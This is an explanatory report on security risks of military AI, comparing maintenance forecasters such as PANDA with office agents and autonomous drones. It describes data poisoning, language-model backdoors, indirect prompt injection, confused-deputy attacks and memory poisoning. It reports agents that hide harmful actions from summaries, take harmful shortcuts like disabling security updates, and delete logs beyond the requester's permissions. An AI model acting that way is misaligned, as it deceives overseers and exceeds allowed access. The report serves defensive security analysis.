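# Security risks of agentic and edge-deployed military AI compared with predictive analytics tools

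## What are predictive, agentic and edge-deployed AI in military use?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in drone footage, forecasting when an aircraft part will fail, drafting a staff paper or steering a munition. For years these systems usually produced predictions, which a person read and then used or ignored. More recently, armed forces have also begun to field AI agents that carry out tasks on computer networks, and models that run on drones, vehicles and laptops far from any data centre. A system can have either of these properties without the other, although discussions of military AI often conflate them. Each property gives an attacker different opportunities.

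### Two separate distinctions

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) divides military models into four types: generative AI, classification, prediction and autonomy. These types help describe what a model computes, but what happens to its output and where it runs matter more for security.

Predictive tools are software that forecasts, scores or classifies from data and hands the result to a person. Some only report that result, while others recommend by ranking options or proposing a course of action. Both count as predictive because nothing happens until a person acts. Agentic systems, or agents, act on their own output, pursuing a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through software tools. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a short research response for the U.S. Department of Defense, Friar and Payne (2025)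 treat this as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goal and surroundings are, the better it adapts, and the more it does without help.

A model can run in a data centre, in a forward headquarters or on the device itself. Edge deployment means running a model on or near the device that uses it. A server in a command post falls between the data centre and the device. It keeps working when the long-distance link fails, but nearby drones and radios still need a local connection to reach it. In *Onboard AI*, Miller and Lohn (2023) use the title term only for AI that runs directly on a device, and point out that the best-performing vision and language models usually need the abundant computing and electrical power of a data centre.

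Leaving the command post aside, the two distinctions give four combinations, and each has a real example.

| | A person receives the output | The system acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs in a data centre | PANDA, the U.S. Air Force's maintenance forecaster | An office agent on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform |
| Model runs on the device | The Skydio X10D, a reconnaissance drone that recognises objects in its own video | The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 |

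### How each system turns an input into an output or an action

The U.S. Air Force's *PANDA* page describes two methods used by its Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA). One uses the failure history of a component to predict when others like it will fail. The other checks data from an aircraft's sensors for signs that a part is degrading. In both cases, the model has learned from past records which patterns tend to come before a failure, and it compares new data with those patterns. It then produces an alert or a recommendation, and a maintainer decides whether to remove the part. The U.S. Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* reports over 30,000 recommendations and alerts across 16 aircraft communities.

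PANDA also shows that product names can mislead. According to GovConWire, it runs on a commercial product called the C3 Agentic AI Platform, but its maintenance forecasts are still predictive analytics.

The office agent works on text using a language model, which takes a passage and produces a likely continuation piece by piece. A chatbot shows that continuation to the user and stops. In an agent, a surrounding program also gives the model a list of tools, such as searching a folder, reading a mailbox or running code, and the model can output a request to use one. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The model's input can therefore include documents and messages written by other people, and the program carries out some of the model's output as commands.

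The word "agent" covers systems that vary greatly in how far they go along this path. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promised custom agents that perform multi-step tasks and draw on various data sources. Personnel built over 100,000 of them in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Some of the most popular ones draft routine staff papers for a person to review. In security terms, a drafting agent is not far from a predictive tool, while an agent that can send email or update software is much further away.

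A reconnaissance drone's computer receives each video frame as a grid of numbers, one set for each pixel. A neural network trained on many labelled pictures converts the grid into a list of objects, typically with a position, a label and a confidence score for each. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* divides the process into detecting something of interest, classifying it as a vehicle, person or structure, and tracking it from frame to frame. Ukrainian units use the Skydio X10D mainly for reconnaissance. Its software finds and follows vehicles, its video feeds go into Delta (Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield), and people decide how to respond.

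This process does not use a language model, and neither does most drone autonomy. One reason is limited electrical power. *Semantically Aware ISR*, a research call from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced projects agency, puts the computing budget of the smallest class of military drone at single-digit watts, too little for large models that handle images and language together. Ukrainian firms have therefore used small datasets to train small models that fit on cheap chips. Some of the software is free, such as YOLOv8, an open-source object detector mentioned in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drone AI as a system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly towards a match. It does not understand the situation as an operator does. Because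 such a system does not take instructions in ordinary language, an attacker has to manipulate what its camera sees.

A system can also run at the edge without being agentic. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of listening posts that CSIS describes, puts a shoebox-sized computer behind each acoustic dish. The computer separates drones and missiles from cars and birds, classifies the threat by its sound and sends the result to Delta, typically within 12 seconds. It does all of this processing on the device and takes no action beyond reporting.

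Last-mile guidance falls between the X10D and a weapon that selects its own target, because the software acts by steering the drone but a person chooses the target. A pilot picks an object on the screen, and the drone tracks it and keeps flying toward it even after jamming cuts the video link. The Kyiv Independent attributes this to "fairly simple machine vision software" and compares it with the focus tracking in an ordinary camera.

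U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to fit this definition. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent it towards an area with no radio link and no designated target, and left its software to find an object of a type it had learned to recognise. The account relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and investigators who examined the wreckage, so it has physical evidence behind it but comes from one side of the war.

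Such a drone may run much the same recognition software as a reconnaissance drone, but the label goes to the flight controls instead of to a screen. Like an office agent, the drone acts, but it can only fly, search, steer and explode, while an office agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow. A laptop that runs a language model offline, with permission to execute commands, would have the same place in the table as the drone but the wide range of actions of an office agent.

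A military AI system has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each action, and a human "on the loop" if a person watches and can intervene. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), these are not universally agreed legal categories, and real control depends on the system's design, how a force uses it and whether an operator can intervene before the strike. A person who is formally "on the loop" cannot intervene if the drone has no radio link.

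### From Project Maven to agents and autonomous drones

The American part of this history usually starts on 26 April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, to apply computer vision to the drone video that intelligence analysts were watching by eye. By that December, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and analysts supporting drone missions against the Islamic State had the software. Maven's leaders presented it as decision support with a human in the loop. Google, an early contractor, chose not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over the work.

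Maven then moved from reporting what it detected towards recommending actions. In an early exercise, the software picked out a tank in satellite images, a human approved the target, and the system signalled a rocket launcher to fire. The process took 743 minutes, which later versions cut to under one minute. In February 2024, U.S. forces used Maven to narrow down targets in Iraq and Syria, and it contributed to more than 85 airstrikes. By 2026, it included a tool that recommends which bombers and munitions to assign to which targets. The Pentagon says a person still approves the strike.

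Military AI agents grew out of commercial language models. Friar and Payne date the spread of the term "agentic AI" to around December 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a system to help planners generate courses of action and test them in AI-run wargames. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop agentic workflows. GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 and added a tool for building agents in the spring of 2026.

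Autonomy on the device grew mostly out of the war in Ukraine, where jamming made radio links unreliable. Both sides have increasingly worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. CSIS also concluded in early 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but the 2026 reports have superseded that conclusion. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian forces had already tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers around mid-2024. Humans still normally designate the targets. Ukraine's defence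 ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology.

### Threat models and five questions for the comparison

A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they can reach, what they want and how their success would harm the defender. In a hypothetical threat model for a tool that predicts aircraft maintenance, a foreign intelligence service has broken into a parts supplier, can alter repair records and wants to keep bombers grounded during a crisis. If it succeeded, the air force would lose some number of missions. The sensible defence depends on all four elements. Guards and encryption meant to prevent theft, for example, do little against false repair records from a supplier.

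What an attacker can reach depends on the attack surface, which is the set of all points where someone can put something into a system or take something out. Three kinds of attack on the model come up repeatedly:

- Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that it later errs in a way the attacker wants.
- An adversarial input is an input, digital or physical, that an attacker designs to make a trained model give a wrong answer.
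- Prompt injection places hostile instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model then follows them.

An attacker may also steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to inputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and study it for as long as they like.

In security, least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Friar and Payne list it among the requirements for deploying agents safely. Attestation is a cryptographic check that a device is running the software it should be. An authorisation to operate is the formal decision that a system's security risk is acceptable for use on a military network. The Pentagon's office agents have one for unclassified work.

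Kunertova argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once forces depend on it. This seems mostly right, since spies stole files and armies built decoys long before neural networks existed. Prompt injection is the hardest case for her view, because a forecasting model that reads only sensor values has no instructions for an attacker to hijack. But even prompt injection resembles an old fault in database software, where a program treats data as a command.

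If the consequences are where the systems differ most, a list of attack types will not separate them very well. The same false image could fool a reconnaissance drone and an autonomous one, with very different results. Five questions get at the difference, with the predictive tool as the baseline:

1. What can an attacker reach through the system? This covers data and model weights, and also any accounts, tools or weapons that the system can use.
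2. What does a wrong output do? It may mislead a reader, or it may directly delete a file or steer a munition.
3. How fast does an error spread? One bad forecast can wait in a queue for a maintainer, while an agent can repeat a mistake across a network before anyone looks.
4. Who notices? A person who reads each result has a chance to catch an error, provided that person has the time and knowledge to doubt it.
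5. Can anyone undo it? A maintainer can correct a work order and an administrator can perhaps restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can recall a strike after impact.

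## What can an attacker gain from a predictive tool?

An attacker can corrupt a forecast to cause a bad decision, or read the forecast and its underlying records to learn a force's condition. Most published research concerns corruption. For maintenance and supply tools, however, stealing this information is probably more useful to an attacker, because the safeguards that catch false forecasts don't prevent copying.

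### From a sensor reading to a parts order

In a hypothetical example, a sensor records the vibration of a helicopter gearbox on every flight. After landing, the readings go into a database with the aircraft's flying hours and repair history. A model compares this data with the records of earlier gearboxes and forecasts a failure within 40 flying hours. A maintainer sees the alert, inspects the gearbox and decides whether to replace it. Meanwhile, a supply analyst adds up the forecasts for the whole base and orders next month's gearboxes.

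Supply analysts also use forecasts from PANDA, the U.S. Air Force's maintenance forecasting tool, to stock parts, according to *Improving U.S. Air Force Mission Capability with AI* by C3 AI, which co-developed the tool. The Air Force expects predictions of aircraft health to help mission planners choose the "most reliable force package", so a forecast can affect which aircraft fly a mission as well as which go in for repair.

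An attacker can tamper with the training data, the live data, the model or the result on the screen. Live data offer the most direct route to a single aircraft. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things* (2019) models such an attack on an aircraft maintenance system. The attacker shifts sensor readings too little to set off the check for faulty data, and the model then predicts the failure too late. The false readings can enter through the sensor, the network or the program that processes them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) classifies such attacks as evasion, which works only while the attacker can keep altering the readings.

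An attacker needs access to the server to change the model or the display, but little knowledge of machine learning. They could then raise the threshold for alerts across the fleet or delete one alert from a maintainer's list. Both changes leave evidence, because an administrator can compare the software with a clean copy and a maintainer can check the raw readings. Poisoned training data are harder to trace, because the forecast is wrong even though the software is genuine and the live readings are accurate.

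### How false records shift a forecast

Many forecasting tools use regression, which fits a formula to past records. In linear regression, the simplest version, the forecast is w·x + b, where x holds the inputs (vibration and flying hours, say) and w and b are learned numbers. Training chooses w and b to minimise the mean squared error:

(1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of records and yᵢ is the outcome in record i, such as the hours a gearbox lasted. The training procedure has no way to distinguish false records from true ones, so it adjusts the formula to fit both.

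To shift an average substantially, an attacker needs either many false records or extreme ones. Suppose a tool forecasts a part's life as the average of its records, and 900 true records average 1,000 hours. Adding 100 false records of 1,300 hours raises the forecast by only 30 hours. To raise it by 100 hours, the attacker could add 100 records of 2,000 hours, which an analyst would probably notice, or 450 records of 1,300 hours, which look more plausible. The shift equals the false records' share of the data multiplied by their distance from the true average, so the same false records have less effect when there is more true data.

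*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, and used data on health care, loans and real estate. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) adds an attacker who wants to stay hidden, and treats the attack as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the defender trains a model as usual on a mix of genuine and false records. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for the false records that will cause the largest error after that training, with a penalty for records that look suspicious. The resulting attacks got past existing defences, and in some cases a defended model performed worse than an unprotected one.

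The paper assumes a worst case in which the attacker knows the training data and the type of model. Its argument about cost still seems to fit armed forces well. Organisations tend to buy similar sensors from a few suppliers, so one flaw can give access to many devices at little extra cost. The attacker can then add many slightly false records instead of a few very false ones. The paper also proposes a defence, BayesClean, which rejects records that fall outside the model's predicted range, adjusted for the model's uncertainty. It improves on earlier methods when the attack is stealthy and there are many false records.

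### How little poison does a backdoor need?

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The amount of poisoned data needed for this can be very different. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion learned numbers each. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

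A hundred poisoned documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. It was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it, probably because the trigger appears nowhere in the clean text. In the gearbox example, every true record pulls the average back, whereas a clean document without the trigger gives the model little reason to unlearn its response to the trigger. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a finished model, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

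Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, additional clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly warns that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

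*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained models on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent issue a command that would download and run a script from the attacker's website. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The trigger in that test was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur on the victim's computer without the attacker's help. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Tests of the models' ordinary abilities did not reveal the backdoor.

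That 0.1% came to about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 gibberish documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to about 500,000 tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on their largest model. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a different minimum for planting hidden tool use through fine-tuning. Across 161 runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour at one stage of training, but the broader finding that clean data alone may not dilute a backdoor has held up.

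None of these experiments gives a number for a small forecasting model. A linear formula has no room to store a rare exception, so poisoning it generally means shifting the whole fit, and the share of false data matters again. Larger neural networks that forecast from sensor histories can hold a backdoor. In *BACKTIME* (2024), the attacker picks moments in the training data, adds a faint pattern to the readings just before each one and replaces the readings that follow with a chosen sequence. The trained model forecasts normally until the pattern appears, then predicts the chosen sequence. To use this against a maintenance tool, the attacker would need to corrupt the training records and later get the pattern into an aircraft's live readings.

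The other big difference is access to training data. Language models learn from web pages that anyone can write, while PANDA learns from data on the Air Force's own aircraft. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the victim trains on public or outside data that someone has already poisoned. *TimeGuard* (2026) criticises another attack on forecasting, BadTime, for assuming control over every input, since inputs usually come from several sources. But small datasets help the attacker. If a rare part has failed only 60 times in a fleet's history, 20 false failure records would make up a quarter of the new total. An attacker inside one repair contractor might be able to add that many.

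### What maintenance records reveal together

An attacker can steal a predictive tool's data without changing anything. Aviation Week's *USAF’s Big Data Approach To Logistics And Predictive Maintenance* lists some of the data that reach the Air Force's logistics staff, including aircraft health, parts supplies, fuel levels, base protection, and aircraft in long-term maintenance. The service wants to combine these data because together they support better planning, and an enemy would want the combined data for the same reason.

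In a hypothetical squadron of 12 aircraft, a depot record shows that three are in long-term maintenance. Parts orders show that four more are waiting for gearboxes, and a supplier's schedule puts delivery six weeks away. A deployment plan calls for six aircraft next month. No single record reveals that the squadron is unready, and a clerk might send any one of them without much thought. Together, they show that only five aircraft are usable for a deployment that needs six. If the enemy also obtained a forecast that two of the five will soon need new engines, it would learn that the shortage is about to get worse.

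A predictive tool has already done much of the analysis an attacker would need. A list that ranks aircraft by reliability for mission planners also identifies the least reliable ones. *New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness* (Myers, 2022) describes a model meant to look three years ahead, so stolen forecasts could stay useful for longer than data on current repairs. Some general information about readiness is already public. *Marine Corps Osprey squadrons get AI tool to boost readiness rates* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps' new tool follows scrutiny from lawmakers of the aircraft's plummeting readiness. An enemy can learn from such scrutiny that the fleet has a problem, but would need internal data to learn which squadron has it this month.

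Data theft is more valuable when the data is held in a large central store. C3 AI describes PANDA as monitoring 3,110 aircraft, with more than 800 active users. A stolen account would probably not give access to all the data, but an attacker who took over the central system might see the condition of much of the fleet. A maintenance computer on one warship would normally hold mostly that ship's records. The U.S. Navy may soon have both arrangements. ExecutiveBiz's *Air, Fathom Seek to Transform Navy Maintenance Capabilities* reports that two companies plan to combine maintenance AI already aboard warships with a "single source of truth" for Navy maintenance data. Sailors could still complete work orders offline.

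Spreading the data across many devices also creates risks. A ship or vehicle is easier to reach physically than a guarded data centre, and devices that share software can share a flaw. A security team can watch one central store for unusual downloads more easily than hundreds of scattered computers. A breach of the central store may therefore be less likely, but it would expose far more. A predictive tool can pose a greater risk to confidentiality than an autonomous drone, because capturing the drone exposes only the data it carries and can reach.

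An attacker could also intercept data in transit. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the U.S. Congress's audit office, describes a 2020 Army experiment that sent data from ground combat vehicles to command networks. Army officials want vehicles to send alerts about their operational status and maintenance needs. Anyone who could read those alerts would know which vehicles were out of action without breaking into the database.

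### What limits the damage from a false forecast

An attacker who falsifies a forecast still has to fool people who know the equipment. A maintainer can open the gearbox, compare the forecast with the repair log and ask why a healthy part needs replacing. There is usually time for these checks because the warning comes before the failure and ordered parts take time to arrive. Gazzetta.gr's *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες επιστρατεύουν την AI* covers a Marine Corps forecasting project announced in October 2026. It says that the tool will support technicians' decisions and that wrong forecasts would probably lead to needless replacements and extra cost.

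Review works less well when an attacker hides a warning, because a maintainer cannot question an alert that never appears. Army and Navy officials told GAO that predictive maintenance might have prevented some accidents involving Apache helicopters and Super Hornet jets. Suppressing such a warning could lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew. Scheduled inspections give maintainers a second chance to find the fault, and they were still in place in 2022. GAO reported that the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, and that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not regularly use forecasts to postpone preventive maintenance on any aircraft. Some Army officials still considered predictive maintenance somewhat experimental.

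That caution limited what an attacker could achieve, but it also limited the benefits, and GAO recommended that the services plan for wider use. If forecasts start to replace scheduled inspections, a false forecast will do more harm, and it may be hard to spot. Gazzetta.gr reports that in April 2026 Lieutenant General William Swan named nearly 90% accuracy as a benchmark for useful tools. At that level, roughly one forecast in ten would be wrong even without an attack, so a few malicious errors could pass as normal ones. GAO found that the services generally lacked measures for evaluating the results, which would make a slow decline in accuracy even harder to notice.

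Kunertova, writing for the Atlantic Council, judges it comparatively unlikely that an adversary would attack NATO over its predictive maintenance models. This is an expert judgement rather than a measured rate, given to explain why the project's workshop studied an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system instead. It is convincing for sabotage, because the attacker needs good access and might cause only a few unnecessary repairs. It is less convincing for theft, because her interviewees and workshop participants put espionage in suppliers' private laboratories among the most likely actions against military AI, and suppliers build and run many predictive tools.

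### Lavender and the limits of human review

In a targeting system, a person also decides whether to act on a prediction, but how much protection this provides depends on what that person checks. Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly marks people as suspected militants. The Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed it in April 2024 and shared the accounts behind their story with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Their investigation relied on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

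+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reports that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. According to the summary published by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The investigation put the system's error rate at about 10%.

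The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly accurate, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they saw people do. Six interviews cannot establish how common the 20-second check was across the army.

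If the reported figures are right, the review could not have caught most mistakes. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and checking that a target is male does not show whether he is a militant. If 10% of the whole list were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, may be part of the problem, but the reported procedure also did not require officers to look for the evidence that would have exposed an error. There was also less time to catch errors. The Conversation describes another reported system, Where's Daddy?, that monitored people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families.

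These errors occurred without enemy interference. An enemy that could corrupt the underlying data might hide its own members or direct strikes at other people, and a 20-second check would probably not reveal either. As reported, Lavender is still a predictive tool because a person authorises the strike, which puts it in the same category as PANDA. However, a false result in Lavender could kill a family, whereas one in PANDA usually leads to an inspection.

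## What changes when the system acts on its own conclusions?

An attacker who falsifies a forecast has to get it past a person before anything happens, but false input to an agent only has to get past the software. The attacker may also be able to give the agent commands in ordinary language and use whatever access it has, which predictive tools rarely allow.

### One false stock record, two systems

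In a hypothetical example, an airbase has four spare gearboxes, and an attacker inside a supplier's network changes the record to 40. A forecasting tool reads the record and cuts its recommended order for next month from ten gearboxes to none. The recommendation then waits for a supply analyst to review it. If the analyst knows the base has never held 40 gearboxes, the attack ends there, and the software has taken no action.

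Now suppose that an agent with permission to order and route parts reads the same record. Before anyone looks, it could:

1. cancel the ten gearboxes on order
2. offer 15 "surplus" gearboxes to a second base
3. offer another 15 to a third base
4. book a truck to the second base
5. book a truck to the third base
6. save a note for later that the first base is overstocked

If agents at the other two bases each accept the offer and cancel their own order, that adds four actions, for a total of ten. The first person to notice might be a truck driver who comes to collect 15 gearboxes and finds four. Cancelling the trucks is easy, but the supplier may already have promised the cancelled gearboxes to other customers, so all three bases could run short. The saved note could also mislead the agent again after someone has corrected the stock record.

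An ordinary reordering program with no AI in it could make the first of these mistakes, and a rule that sends every cancellation to a person would stop the agent at step 1. But an agent can do more than a reordering program, and it also reads more. If the stock record has a comments box, the forecasting formula doesn't use the text in it, but the agent's language model reads that text along with everything else, so an attacker can write an instruction there.

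### What each part of an agent exposes

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security and rates agents on seven dimensions: how far the designers can trust the inputs, how sensitive the data is, who decides the sequence of steps, what actions the agent can take, what it remembers, which tools it can use and how users interact with it. More flexibility on any of these generally gives attackers more opportunities. A maintenance forecaster would rate low on nearly all of them, and the main exception would be the sensitivity of its data.

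An agent inherits its model's weaknesses, including any backdoor planted during training. Kim and colleagues consider such an attack severe but less practical than others, because the attacker needs access to the agent's internals. An attack that requires control of only a web page or a document is much easier to start.

Tools connect the model to that outside material. Some tools retrieve information, for example by searching a folder, while others change something, for example by sending an email. Either kind is fairly safe alone, but an agent that can both read suppliers' messages and place orders could let any supplier influence those orders through a message. The tools themselves are also a risk, because the model chooses among them by reading their makers' descriptions, and a malicious maker can hide instructions in a description.

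If an agent has long-term memory, an attack can keep affecting it after it has finished reading the malicious document. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. Instructions in an untrusted document or website could enter the app's long-term memory, after which the app sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Poisoned training data also has lasting effects, but only after someone trains a model on it, whereas a false memory can affect the agent's next task.

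The damage a hijacked agent can do depends largely on its permissions. An agent that can only draft purchase orders produces a bad draft, but one that can also sign them lets the attacker spend money.

Other agents add one more source of text that the model may trust too much. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 94.4% of the tested agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and 100% to attacks that exploited their trust in another agent. The 100% figure is alarming, but research on groups of agents is still limited. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 attack studies with public code or data and found that most of the evidence concerned single agents. Less of it covered long-running attacks and complex groups of agents, which most closely resemble the three-base example.

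### Why a language model can mistake data for an order

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. In the supply agent, that sequence might contain the developer's rules, the officer's request, the stock record and a supplier's email. The model uses all of them to predict the next token. A British official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* said the model does not distinguish data from instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

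Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to treat everything inside them as data. This makes the model more likely to behave correctly, but a well-written email can undo that effect. Other kinds of computing enforce the separation between data and instructions more firmly. An operating system can mark a region of memory so that the processor can store data there but cannot run it as code. A database can receive the structure of a query separately from the values a user typed in, so a value cannot become part of the command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses both as examples of what language models lack.

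A strict rule against following instructions found in data would also make many agents much less useful. A supplier's email might include an instruction to start using a different form for urgent orders, which a good supply agent should follow. The same email might include an instruction to send the parts to a new address, which could be a genuine change or an attempt at theft. The agent can't tell from the format of these instructions which one to follow.

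Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the agent's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in material that the agent will read later. The Record gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruitment system to approve the applicant. The indirect form seems more dangerous to armed forces because the attacker doesn't need an account on a military network, only a way to get the agent to read a document. Images or sound can also carry the instructions.

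### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with partner cyber security agencies in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, applied it to AI agents in May 2026. In its example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments.

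The agent already has a valid account in the payment system, so the attacker doesn't have to break in. The logs show a trusted agent doing its normal work, which delays detection. With the predictive tool in the gearbox example, by contrast, an attacker who wanted to delete an alert needed access to the server.

In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has write access to every file on the organisation's computers. An insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, even though the insider isn't allowed to delete logs.

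In ordinary software, the usual fix is to have the deputy use the requester's permissions instead of its own. That would stop the insider if the agent knows who sent the request. It works less well when the agent reads a rule, a request and six emails and then decides to cancel an order, because nobody can reliably say which of them caused the decision. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that current defences try to separate instructions from data in a technology that doesn't distinguish between them.

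### The Five Eyes guidance and military use

The Five Eyes guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration risks include permissions that the system checks once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks include harmful shortcuts. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
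- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one failure can spread to many components.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents share a task and nobody can reconstruct which decision caused the error.

In the introduction to their guidance, the agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But they also note there that agents already operate in the defence sector and support "mission-critical capabilities". They later recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would hardly be needed if organisations used agents only for low-risk work. Perhaps the agencies expect some organisations to go further than advised and want to help them do so carefully.

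Many of the drafting agents on GenAI.mil probably meet the standard, as long as a person reviews each draft. Thunderforge, which helps military planners develop courses of action, would be hard to classify as non-sensitive. The supply agent might seem low-risk because its work is clerical, but the orders, repairs and delivery dates it reads are, when combined, as sensitive as a forecasting tool's records.

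Armed forces may still decide that the benefits justify the risk, particularly if staff shortages already delay parts deliveries. The guidance suggests looking at alternatives first, including dropping tasks that aren't worth doing. For routine reordering, a simple program with a few fixed rules might provide most of the benefit without a language model.

### How often does prompt injection succeed?

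Much of the evidence comes from public competitions in which people try to make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused more than 62,000 violations of the agents' rules. Indirect injection succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct injection. When the researchers reused a selected set of attacks, most models failed almost every test within ten tries.

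*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which participants controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code file. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer hid that action. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting email mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Such concealment matters for human oversight because a user who read only the summary would see nothing wrong.

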